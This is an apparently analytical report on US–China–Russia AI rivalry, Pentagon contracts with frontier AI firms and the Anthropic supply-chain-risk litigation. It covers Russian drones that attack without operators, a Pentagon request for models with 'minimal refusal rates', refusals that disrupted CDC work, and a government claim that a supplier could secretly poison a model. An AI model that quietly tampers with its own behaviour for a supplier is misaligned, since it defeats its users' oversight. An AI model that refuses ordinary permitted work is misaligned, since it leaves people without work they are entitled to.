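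Chinese companies want to compete at the frontier of AI. One start-up's model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when it was released. But a start-up's ambition isn't evidence of a national plan, just as OpenAI's plans aren't evidence of what the Pentagon wants.

The evidence is consistent with China wanting to be a leader in AI and to use it everywhere. It doesn't show a state-led sprint to superintelligence, but it also doesn't rule out that Beijing would start one if it had more chips or became more afraid of American progress.

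### Russia adapts other countries' models

The best public evidence on Russia comes from two studies by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* covers weapons, and *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* covers the software commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces.

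For both studies, researchers read official documents and statements and followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels where engineers and volunteers discuss the equipment they are building. For the drone study, they also interviewed Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts on Russia's forces. These sources give an unusually detailed picture of front-line technology but a less complete one of classified programmes. Both Russian engineers and Ukrainian soldiers may also have reasons to exaggerate what Russian weapons can do.

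CSIS found that Russia isn't competing with the major powers to build frontier models. Its developers adapt open-weight models for government and military use, including Meta's Llama, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Russia's national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and concentrates on applying AI.

The strategy's compute target shows how far Russia is from the frontier. The target is to expand the country's capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop, or 10^18 calculations a second, by 2030. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI needed 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5. If every machine in the national total ran at full speed on nothing else, that would take about two years at one exaflop and nearly 29 years at 0.073 exaflops. The comparison is rough, because a computer's speed depends on how precise its calculations have to be,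 but Russia is clearly not planning to match OpenAI.

Russia also depends on foreign hardware. CSIS examined 705 components that support AI in drones and other uncrewed systems recovered from Russian forces. American companies accounted for about 69 per cent of the memory hardware, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. China supplied less than 9 per cent of the total. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics that reached Russia despite sanctions.

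### AI in Russian drones and command posts

The most advanced Russian system that CSIS describes is the V2U, a drone that has probably chosen and attacked targets in Ukraine without a human operator. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find enough computing power on board to recognise objects and make decisions. The drones also flew where jamming would have cut off a remote pilot, and seemed to use painted markings to recognise and follow one another. CSIS says that Russia has kept using and modifying the V2U despite civilian casualties.

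Missing radio parts are strong evidence that nobody was steering these drones, but weaker evidence that their software chooses targets well. Intercepted drones also can't show how many Russia has. CSIS describes "functional independence" only in particular front-line tasks.

The Lancet is a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Ruzic cites open-source counts of roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, the drones used in those strikes cost at most $98 million, about the price of three American Reaper drones. Many of their targets, such as self-propelled guns and air defence launchers, cost several million dollars each.

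Russia claimed that 77.7 per cent of its Lancet drones hit their targets, but the figure deserves caution because Russia built and used them. It is also weak evidence of how well the drones' AI works. Lancets have used smuggled Nvidia modules for autonomous targeting, but a human operator or a second drone that found the target might have contributed more to a hit. In January 2026, for example, a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun after a reconnaissance drone sent the coordinates.

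The manufacturer improves the Lancet quickly. Ruzic says the company's engineers respond within weeks when operators report a problem, such as short range or a weak warhead. Western programmes typically take five to ten years to turn an idea into a weapon in use. Ruzic argues that sanctions and battlefield pressure forced Russia to put speed and low cost first, and that this made it more dangerous than richer armies that try to eliminate every risk.

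Russia's record with command software fits that argument less well. For more than 20 years its defence ministry has worked on a single digital system to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. CSIS reports that an earlier version for front-line units had unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Much of the work went to Soviet-era institutes that are good at building missiles but slow to develop software. They still partly use paper questionnaires to find out what users need.

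Russia has done better with small programs for particular jobs. A senior officer in its drone forces said drones now carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions, a figure that includes drones with human pilots. One program, Glaz/Groza, turns drone video into targeting data for artillery and has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. Civilian engineers and volunteers have built many such tools.

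The Russian military rates its own AI on a common scale of technology readiness, from 1 for basic research to 9 for equipment proven in use. It rates image recognition and signal processing at 6 to 9, and software that works with text at only 1 to 3. Its AI is therefore weakest at the work frontier language models do best, such as reading reports and drafting plans.

Autonomous weapons could become more common as Russia collects better data. In 2025 its military began systematically recording drone video, strike results and individual pilots' performance. Developers can use these records to train software to recognise targets. Russian doctrine still calls for AI to support commanders while humans make the decisions, but the V2U drone suggests that front-line practice has already moved away from this.

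### Which rival justifies which policy

Of the two countries, only China gives the United States good reason to worry about losing its lead in frontier models and advanced chips. China is therefore also the stronger reason to bring frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic into defence work. If China's models fell several years behind, American forces might still want good software, but the argument that they need it urgently would be much weaker.

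The rivalry with China justifies some haste, but it doesn't clearly justify Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. Whether it does depends on how quickly Chinese troops put their own models to use, and outsiders know very little about that. The US government's priorities are also less consistent than its talk of a race suggests. Ruzic notes that the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy puts protecting the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China second. The 2022 strategy treated China as the "pacing challenge", the rival American forces should measure themselves against.

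The threat from Russia is a better argument for cheap drones, defences against them, and factories that can change a design in weeks than for the most advanced language models. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command fits this need, as do Ruzic's proposals to judge weapons partly by the cost of each successful strike and to test new ones with allies under battlefield conditions. None of these measures requires the best language model. OpenAI's work with Anduril on stopping drones is relevant to the Russian threat, but giving every Pentagon office the newest chatbot would do little to counter it.

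A longer American lead in AI models gives limited protection against Russia, because Russian developers can download models that others publish. Meta's release of Llama helped them as well as American contractors. Yet if American companies stopped publishing their models, Russia could still use Chinese and French ones.

Limits on the most powerful AI chips might slow a Chinese laboratory but would hardly affect a drone that runs on small commercial parts. To slow Russia's drone programme, Washington would have to stop ordinary American processors and memory from reaching it, and CSIS's count of components shows that sanctions have not done so.

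## Whether rivalry, money or pressure brings AI companies into defence

China's progress gives Washington a reason to want the best American models on military networks, but the companies that build those models may supply them for other reasons. They may want the Pentagon's money, or worry about what the government could do to them if they refuse.

If rivalry with China and Russia is the main motive, companies should accept military work that pays badly, favour projects relevant to those two countries, and give up other income to keep their models out of rivals' hands. If money is the main motive, companies should put in effort roughly in proportion to what they expect to earn, offer discounts only to win customers who will pay later, and be as willing to automate payroll as to plan the defence of Taiwan. If pressure is the main motive, companies should hold back until officials threaten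 them, then accept terms they had resisted.

The reasons companies give in public are weak evidence. It is easy for a company to say it is defending democracy against China, and the message is popular in Washington, so a company might say it whatever its motive. It is more useful to look at what the companies agreed to do, when they agreed and how much the Pentagon paid them.

### From four prototypes to classified networks

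In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract to build prototypes with frontier models. On 14 July it announced similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. According to the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The office's head, Doug Matty, said adopting AI helped to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries", but did not name any.

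OpenAI made its contract sound more like office work than the Pentagon did. The company's examples were helping service members and their families get health care, making data on programmes and purchases easier to use, and defending computer networks. The Pentagon's award notice also mentioned "warfighting". Both descriptions can be true, since the contract covered both kinds of work. Rivalry isn't needed to explain the health care work, though, because a country with no rivals would still want better military health care.

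In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models and handles sensitive but unclassified information. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, more than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026 and had written "tens of millions of prompts". Those users make up over two-fifths of the department's roughly three million staff, but they averaged somewhere between 15 and 75 prompts each over five months, which is not heavy use.

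One reason may be that the government's AI tools were limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that one official said 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. But another official liked the platform enough to turn away staff who had not run their work through AI at least once.

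On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on networks for secret and top secret material. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had permission to operate on those networks. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, the only original GenAI.mil partner whose models had been in classified use.

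Only some of these companies train frontier models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection. Warren (2026) also complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". The Pentagon's announcement gave no prices, so outsiders cannot tell whether these deals are worth more than the 2025 ones.

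Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, called the agreements "long overdue" for reasons that had little to do with China. She told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon is "a world of paper", where people spend their days filling in rigid forms and formatting talking points. The Pentagon has three million staff, and any employer of that size would be a good customer for software that does this work.

### What the contract documents describe

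The fullest account of the 2025 contracts is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many of them heavily redacted, obtained through a lawsuit against the government. According to the article, the companies went well beyond selling software and agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

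The companies were to brief officials on how well their models performed and what future ones might do, forecast the risks of those future models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and train military staff. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In return, the companies could receive test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI.

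This access could be worth more to a company than the fees. A supplier that learns what the Pentagon plans to buy, and helps to write the plan, has an advantage over competitors who see only the published request. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024, sees a conflict of interest in the risk forecasts too, because companies would be reporting on the dangers of their own products. She wants independent assessors to make the forecasts instead.

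Foreign rivals appear in the documents. Google was to inform the Pentagon about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". But the contracts cover all of the armed forces, and The Intercept doesn't report any clause that limits the work to China or Russia. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. Neither country is a competitor in frontier AI. That counts only somewhat against rivalry as the motive, because a supplier doesn't choose which operations its customer carries out.

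An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands. Skilled engineers are scarce, and OpenAI could presumably earn more by assigning them to commercial customers. So it must expect something beyond the immediate fees, perhaps future orders, goodwill or the satisfaction of helping to defend the country.

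Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the engineers were helping to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language quoted in the article is broader and includes intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It is hard to tell how much of the work concerned weapons, partly because the government blacked out the tasks it added later.

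### How little the contracts pay

Anthropic described its contract as a two-year agreement. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in that time, the company would receive an average of $100 million a year. The table below compares that sum with annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Company | Around the time of the contract | $100 million as a share | Latest figure | $100 million as a share |
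|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion (June 2025) | 1% | $50 billion (November 2026) | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | $2.3 billion (first half of 2025) | 4.3% | $67 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.15% |

The OpenAI figures come from BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* and from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter.

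Annualised figures can overstate a fast-growing company's revenue, because it has not yet taken in that much in any year. But $100 million is only 0.3 per cent of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic actually took in during the first nine months of 2026.

Google's parent company earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the contract is worth well under a tenth of one per cent of that. The contract may have mattered more to xAI, which was two years old when it signed and is now part of SpaceX.

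The comparison with current revenue also slightly understates how much money could have mattered. Anthropic could not have known in July 2025 that its revenue would grow so quickly, and a customer that might add 4 per cent to a young company's income is worth some effort. By the time of its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, the sum was becoming trivial relative to its revenue.

Even $100 million a year is probably far too high. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend, and according to Breaking Defense (2025), it would spend the full $800 million on the four companies only if officials exercised every option. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. According to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, the total was still $2 million at the end of March 2026, an amount OpenAI takes in about every 21 minutes at its current rate.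 By then, the Pentagon had extended the contract by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar.

HigherGov shows the same $2 million for Anthropic as of August 2025. These records may leave out money for classified work, and they don't include separate orders such as OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command for training on AI platforms, which is also small.

### How much later orders could add

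A company might accept a small prototype contract in the hope of a much larger one. OpenAI's standard licence fee for governments is $15 a month per user, so licences for all three million Pentagon staff would bring in $540 million a year, about 1 per cent of OpenAI's current revenue. Charges for heavy use would be extra, and they could become much larger if the military ran AI agents around the clock.

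The best figures for federal AI spending as a whole come from *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which the Brookings Institution published in May. It covers 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and could spend up to $91.8 billion if it used them in full. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 per cent of the potential total.

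Denford and colleagues report that committed funds were up 966 per cent on their previous count, which found $675 million. Part of that increase is because the new count covered about 30 months of contracts and the earlier one about 20. The monthly rate still rose sevenfold, from roughly $34 million to $240 million. The method is also rough, because a search for "AI" in contract descriptions can include projects in which AI is a small part and miss others that describe it differently.

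Over 30 months, $7.2 billion is about $2.9 billion a year. If OpenAI had won all of it, from every agency, that annual sum would have been less than 6 per cent of the company's present revenue. Most of the contract value went to other companies. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the dominant suppliers.

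Money explains these contractors' behaviour much better. Palantir made $2.4 billion from government contracts in 2025, or 53.7 per cent of its revenue, according to the consultancy TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. If the Pentagon stopped buying AI, Palantir would be in serious trouble, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little of their revenue.

Defence could still become a substantial business for a frontier company if the government spends most of the potential $91.8 billion and a growing share of what now goes to contractors is spent on models instead. But the government has so far committed only 8 per cent of that sum, and Denford and colleagues think it is still experimenting.

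### What the government's goodwill is worth

Frontier companies have more to gain from Washington as a regulator and ally than as a customer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Plans on that scale depend heavily on data centres, electricity and chips, which the government can make easier or harder to obtain. The White House devoted one of the three parts of its 2025 Action Plan to building this infrastructure. A small improvement in policy could be worth far more than $100 million a year.

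Some of the companies' pricing makes sense as an investment in that relationship. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency, according to the GSA (2025), which handles much of the government's buying. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced a multi-year deal that drops the licence fee and halves the price of usage for federal, state, local and tribal governments.

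Giving software away does not bring in quick revenue, but it is a familiar way to win customers who later find it hard to leave. The offer could equally be an attempt to please officials or a sincere effort to help public servants. It covers local governments as well as the Pentagon, so rivalry with China is at most part of the reason.

The 2025 contracts could also help a company reach other buyers. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI announced its Pentagon contract along with a place on the government's central purchasing list, which let every federal agency buy its products.

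The government can also badly harm a company. Axios calculated in March 2026 that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon put more than $60 billion of investors' money at risk, 300 times the ceiling of the contract. In June, during another standoff between Anthropic and the administration, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a government order that could cost it billions.

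Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that government actions and attitudes towards the company could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, but Anthropic had already experienced part of this one.

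### Whether pressure explains the timing

Pressure doesn't explain why the companies first took on defence work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta loosened their rules in 2024, and all four prototype contracts were in place by July 2025. There is no public evidence that the government had threatened any of them by then. The best-known threats came in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models.

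By then the companies were deciding what terms to accept, and pressure better explains some of their decisions. OpenAI made its classified deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's talks failed, and Sam Altman called it "definitely rushed". Google made its deal in the spring, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give way too.

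The order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google acted out of fear. Anthropic's exclusion also left an opening for competitors, and a company that simply wanted the work would have acted just as quickly. xAI had agreed to classified use a few days before Anthropic's talks collapsed, so it can't have been reacting to Anthropic's punishment.

Anthropic did not act like a company that cared only about money or its own safety. It wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It might have expected some reward from the public, and Claude reached the top of Apple's list of free American apps the next day, according to an article reposted by LightSource. But free downloads earn little by themselves, and Anthropic could not have counted on them to make up for angry officials and nervous investors. The investors stayed,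 and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public that November.

The best evidence for rivalry as a motive also comes from Anthropic, which says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon could have paid it under the whole 2025 contract. A company doesn't usually give up that much income over a concern it only professes, though Anthropic may also have hoped to please Washington. Yet concern about China did not persuade Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, so even at Anthropic rivalry was one motive among several.

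### Rivalry as the government's reason to buy

Rivalry can bring a company into defence even if nobody who runs it thinks about China. If fear of China leads Congress to fund military AI, and leads officials to look for suppliers and offer them access, an executive who cares only about profit will take the work because of the rivalry, without sharing that fear. So evidence that a company wants money doesn't show that rivalry played no part in its decision.

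The evidence for this indirect effect is much stronger than for what executives want, because the government says openly why it is buying. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes how the Trump administration reorganised federal AI policy around faster adoption and "global AI dominance", particularly against China. The Biden administration had put more weight on managing risks. Hegseth's January strategy also links speed to competition with rivals. The Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier as a danger to national security also carries more political weight when officials believe they are in a race.

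Rivalry with China is only one reason the Pentagon has money for AI. Project Maven began by analysing drone footage, and American forces have since used AI against Iran. The department would want help with its paperwork even without a Chinese rival. Without a strong competitor, it would probably buy AI more slowly and find it harder to justify such large requests to Congress, but nobody can say how large the difference would be.

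Motives inside the companies are harder to establish. The documents The Intercept obtained set out what the companies promised to do, but do not include the executives' discussions behind those decisions. Motives may also differ within a company, since a chief executive may worry about China while the sales staff have a target to meet. The prices of the May 2026 agreements would be among the most useful missing evidence. If one agreement were worth several billion dollars a year, direct revenue would become a far more convincing explanation.

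Knowing which companies refused would also help. The public knows about the eight that signed and the one that fell out with the Pentagon, but Warren had to ask whether talks with any others had failed. If a company turned down well-paid office work but accepted badly paid work on defending Taiwan, that would be good evidence that rivalry motivated it. So would a company's withdrawal from defence if relations with China greatly improved.

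## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon was preparing for its staff, but they disagreed over the wording of the contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model "for all lawful uses", a version of the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth later made compulsory. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. By early March 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

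A developer can build limits into a model or into software that blocks misuse, but Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises in a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Software on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

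The Pentagon could therefore have signed the contract and broken its promise without Anthropic finding out. But if it meant to keep its promise, it had good reason to care what the contract prohibited.

### From a contract clause to a blacklisting

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

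From December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft wording. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael made two complaints about Anthropic. He said its leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the operation to media reports about the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.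 Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

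Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

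Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that officials more often apply this label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

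### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks failed. The agreement allowed any lawful use, with some limits, and within days OpenAI added a term against deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". Their wording partly supports him, though he had just lost out to a competitor and was not a neutral judge. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's limit adds little to the Pentagon's own rules.

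Two parts of the agreement offer more protection. OpenAI says one clause holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, which became important when Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June. The term on purchased data also goes further than existing law, but it covers only deliberate tracking, so much depends on how officials treat information about Americans that they collect while looking for something else.

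An "any lawful use" clause doesn't help the military much if the model refuses to do the work. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same contract number.

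OpenAI says it rejected those words and the Pentagon removed them. Its spokesperson says the document seems to be an early draft by the Pentagon. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not final. The lawyer promised the correct version without giving a date. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. In the agreement of 27 February, the section with the same heading is completely blacked out.

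Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Outsiders cannot tell whether it got one. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has criticised several of these contracts, thinks minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards".

That may be too strong, because a military model has to discuss subjects that a public chatbot should avoid. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes, a sensible refusal for a public product that would make it useless to an air force planner. Refusals can also disrupt ordinary government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

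A company can also ban particular uses of a model that rarely refuses requests, but it would lose a check that works even when nobody at the company is watching. If OpenAI did train a model to refuse almost nothing, its limits on surveillance and weapons would depend almost entirely on the contract and on whatever monitoring it can do on classified networks.

### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. One of the laws, Section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage the systems, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got malware into the Pentagon's classified networks on a USB drive, according to a commentary in Lawfare.

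Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that this designation was unlawful. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government argued that a company angry about its contract might secretly "poison" a later version of its model. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that the government had no evidence Anthropic would. In her view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

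She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they wouldn't work, but he sent them six identical letters with no such explanation. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

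Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same regardless of the speech.

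The government argued that Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's risk assessment said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

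Officials' own actions also weakened their case that Anthropic was a threat. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. In April 2026, a month after the designation, news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, which it was still testing that summer.

Using a model to look for security flaws under close supervision is less risky than building it into systems that troops rely on in battle, and an unreliable supplier can still make a valuable product. The government could have made these points, but it gave Lin no evidence to explain why it wanted to work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

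Lin blocked Trump's order to federal agencies, the designation under Section 3252, and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to end its contracts and buy from someone else.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

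The other designation is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review that designation. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the court refused to suspend it while the case went ahead. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict".

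On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference, because the definition depends on the company's actions rather than its motives.

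Anthropic argued that it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

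Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. He thought the lack of advance warning didn't matter, because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it meant deliberate and deceptive interference, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security.

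| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No (majority); yes (dissent) |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless, if an error at all |

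The rulings on the two statutes can both be right, because Congress worded the statutes differently. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive, because both courts considered the same dispute and many of the same statements.

Lin has the stronger argument about the broadest measures. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term may explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from it, but not why a company that sells boots to the army should stop using Claude. The narrower exclusion is harder to judge, because the Pentagon would have had some reason to remove Claude even if Amodei had never spoken to a reporter.

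The majority's reading is too broad. Every frontier company shapes its models through training, and every model sometimes refuses requests. If that counts as manipulation regardless of motive, a Pentagon chief could probably designate any of these companies.

Katsas has a point about updates. Lin relied on evidence that the Pentagon and its contractors test each version of Claude before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. A buyer that regularly needs new models must have some trust in the company that trains them. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

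### What is in force, and the request for a rehearing

Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work under the 2018 law, as Michael said in early September, a week after Lin's ruling, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and with defence contractors' civilian operations. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

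On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its arguments. Anthropic claims that the ruling gives the Pentagon's chief "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he used a single sentence citing urgency to skip the notice Congress required. It also claims that the majority overlooked his statements about the company's ideology, and that it got less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations do.

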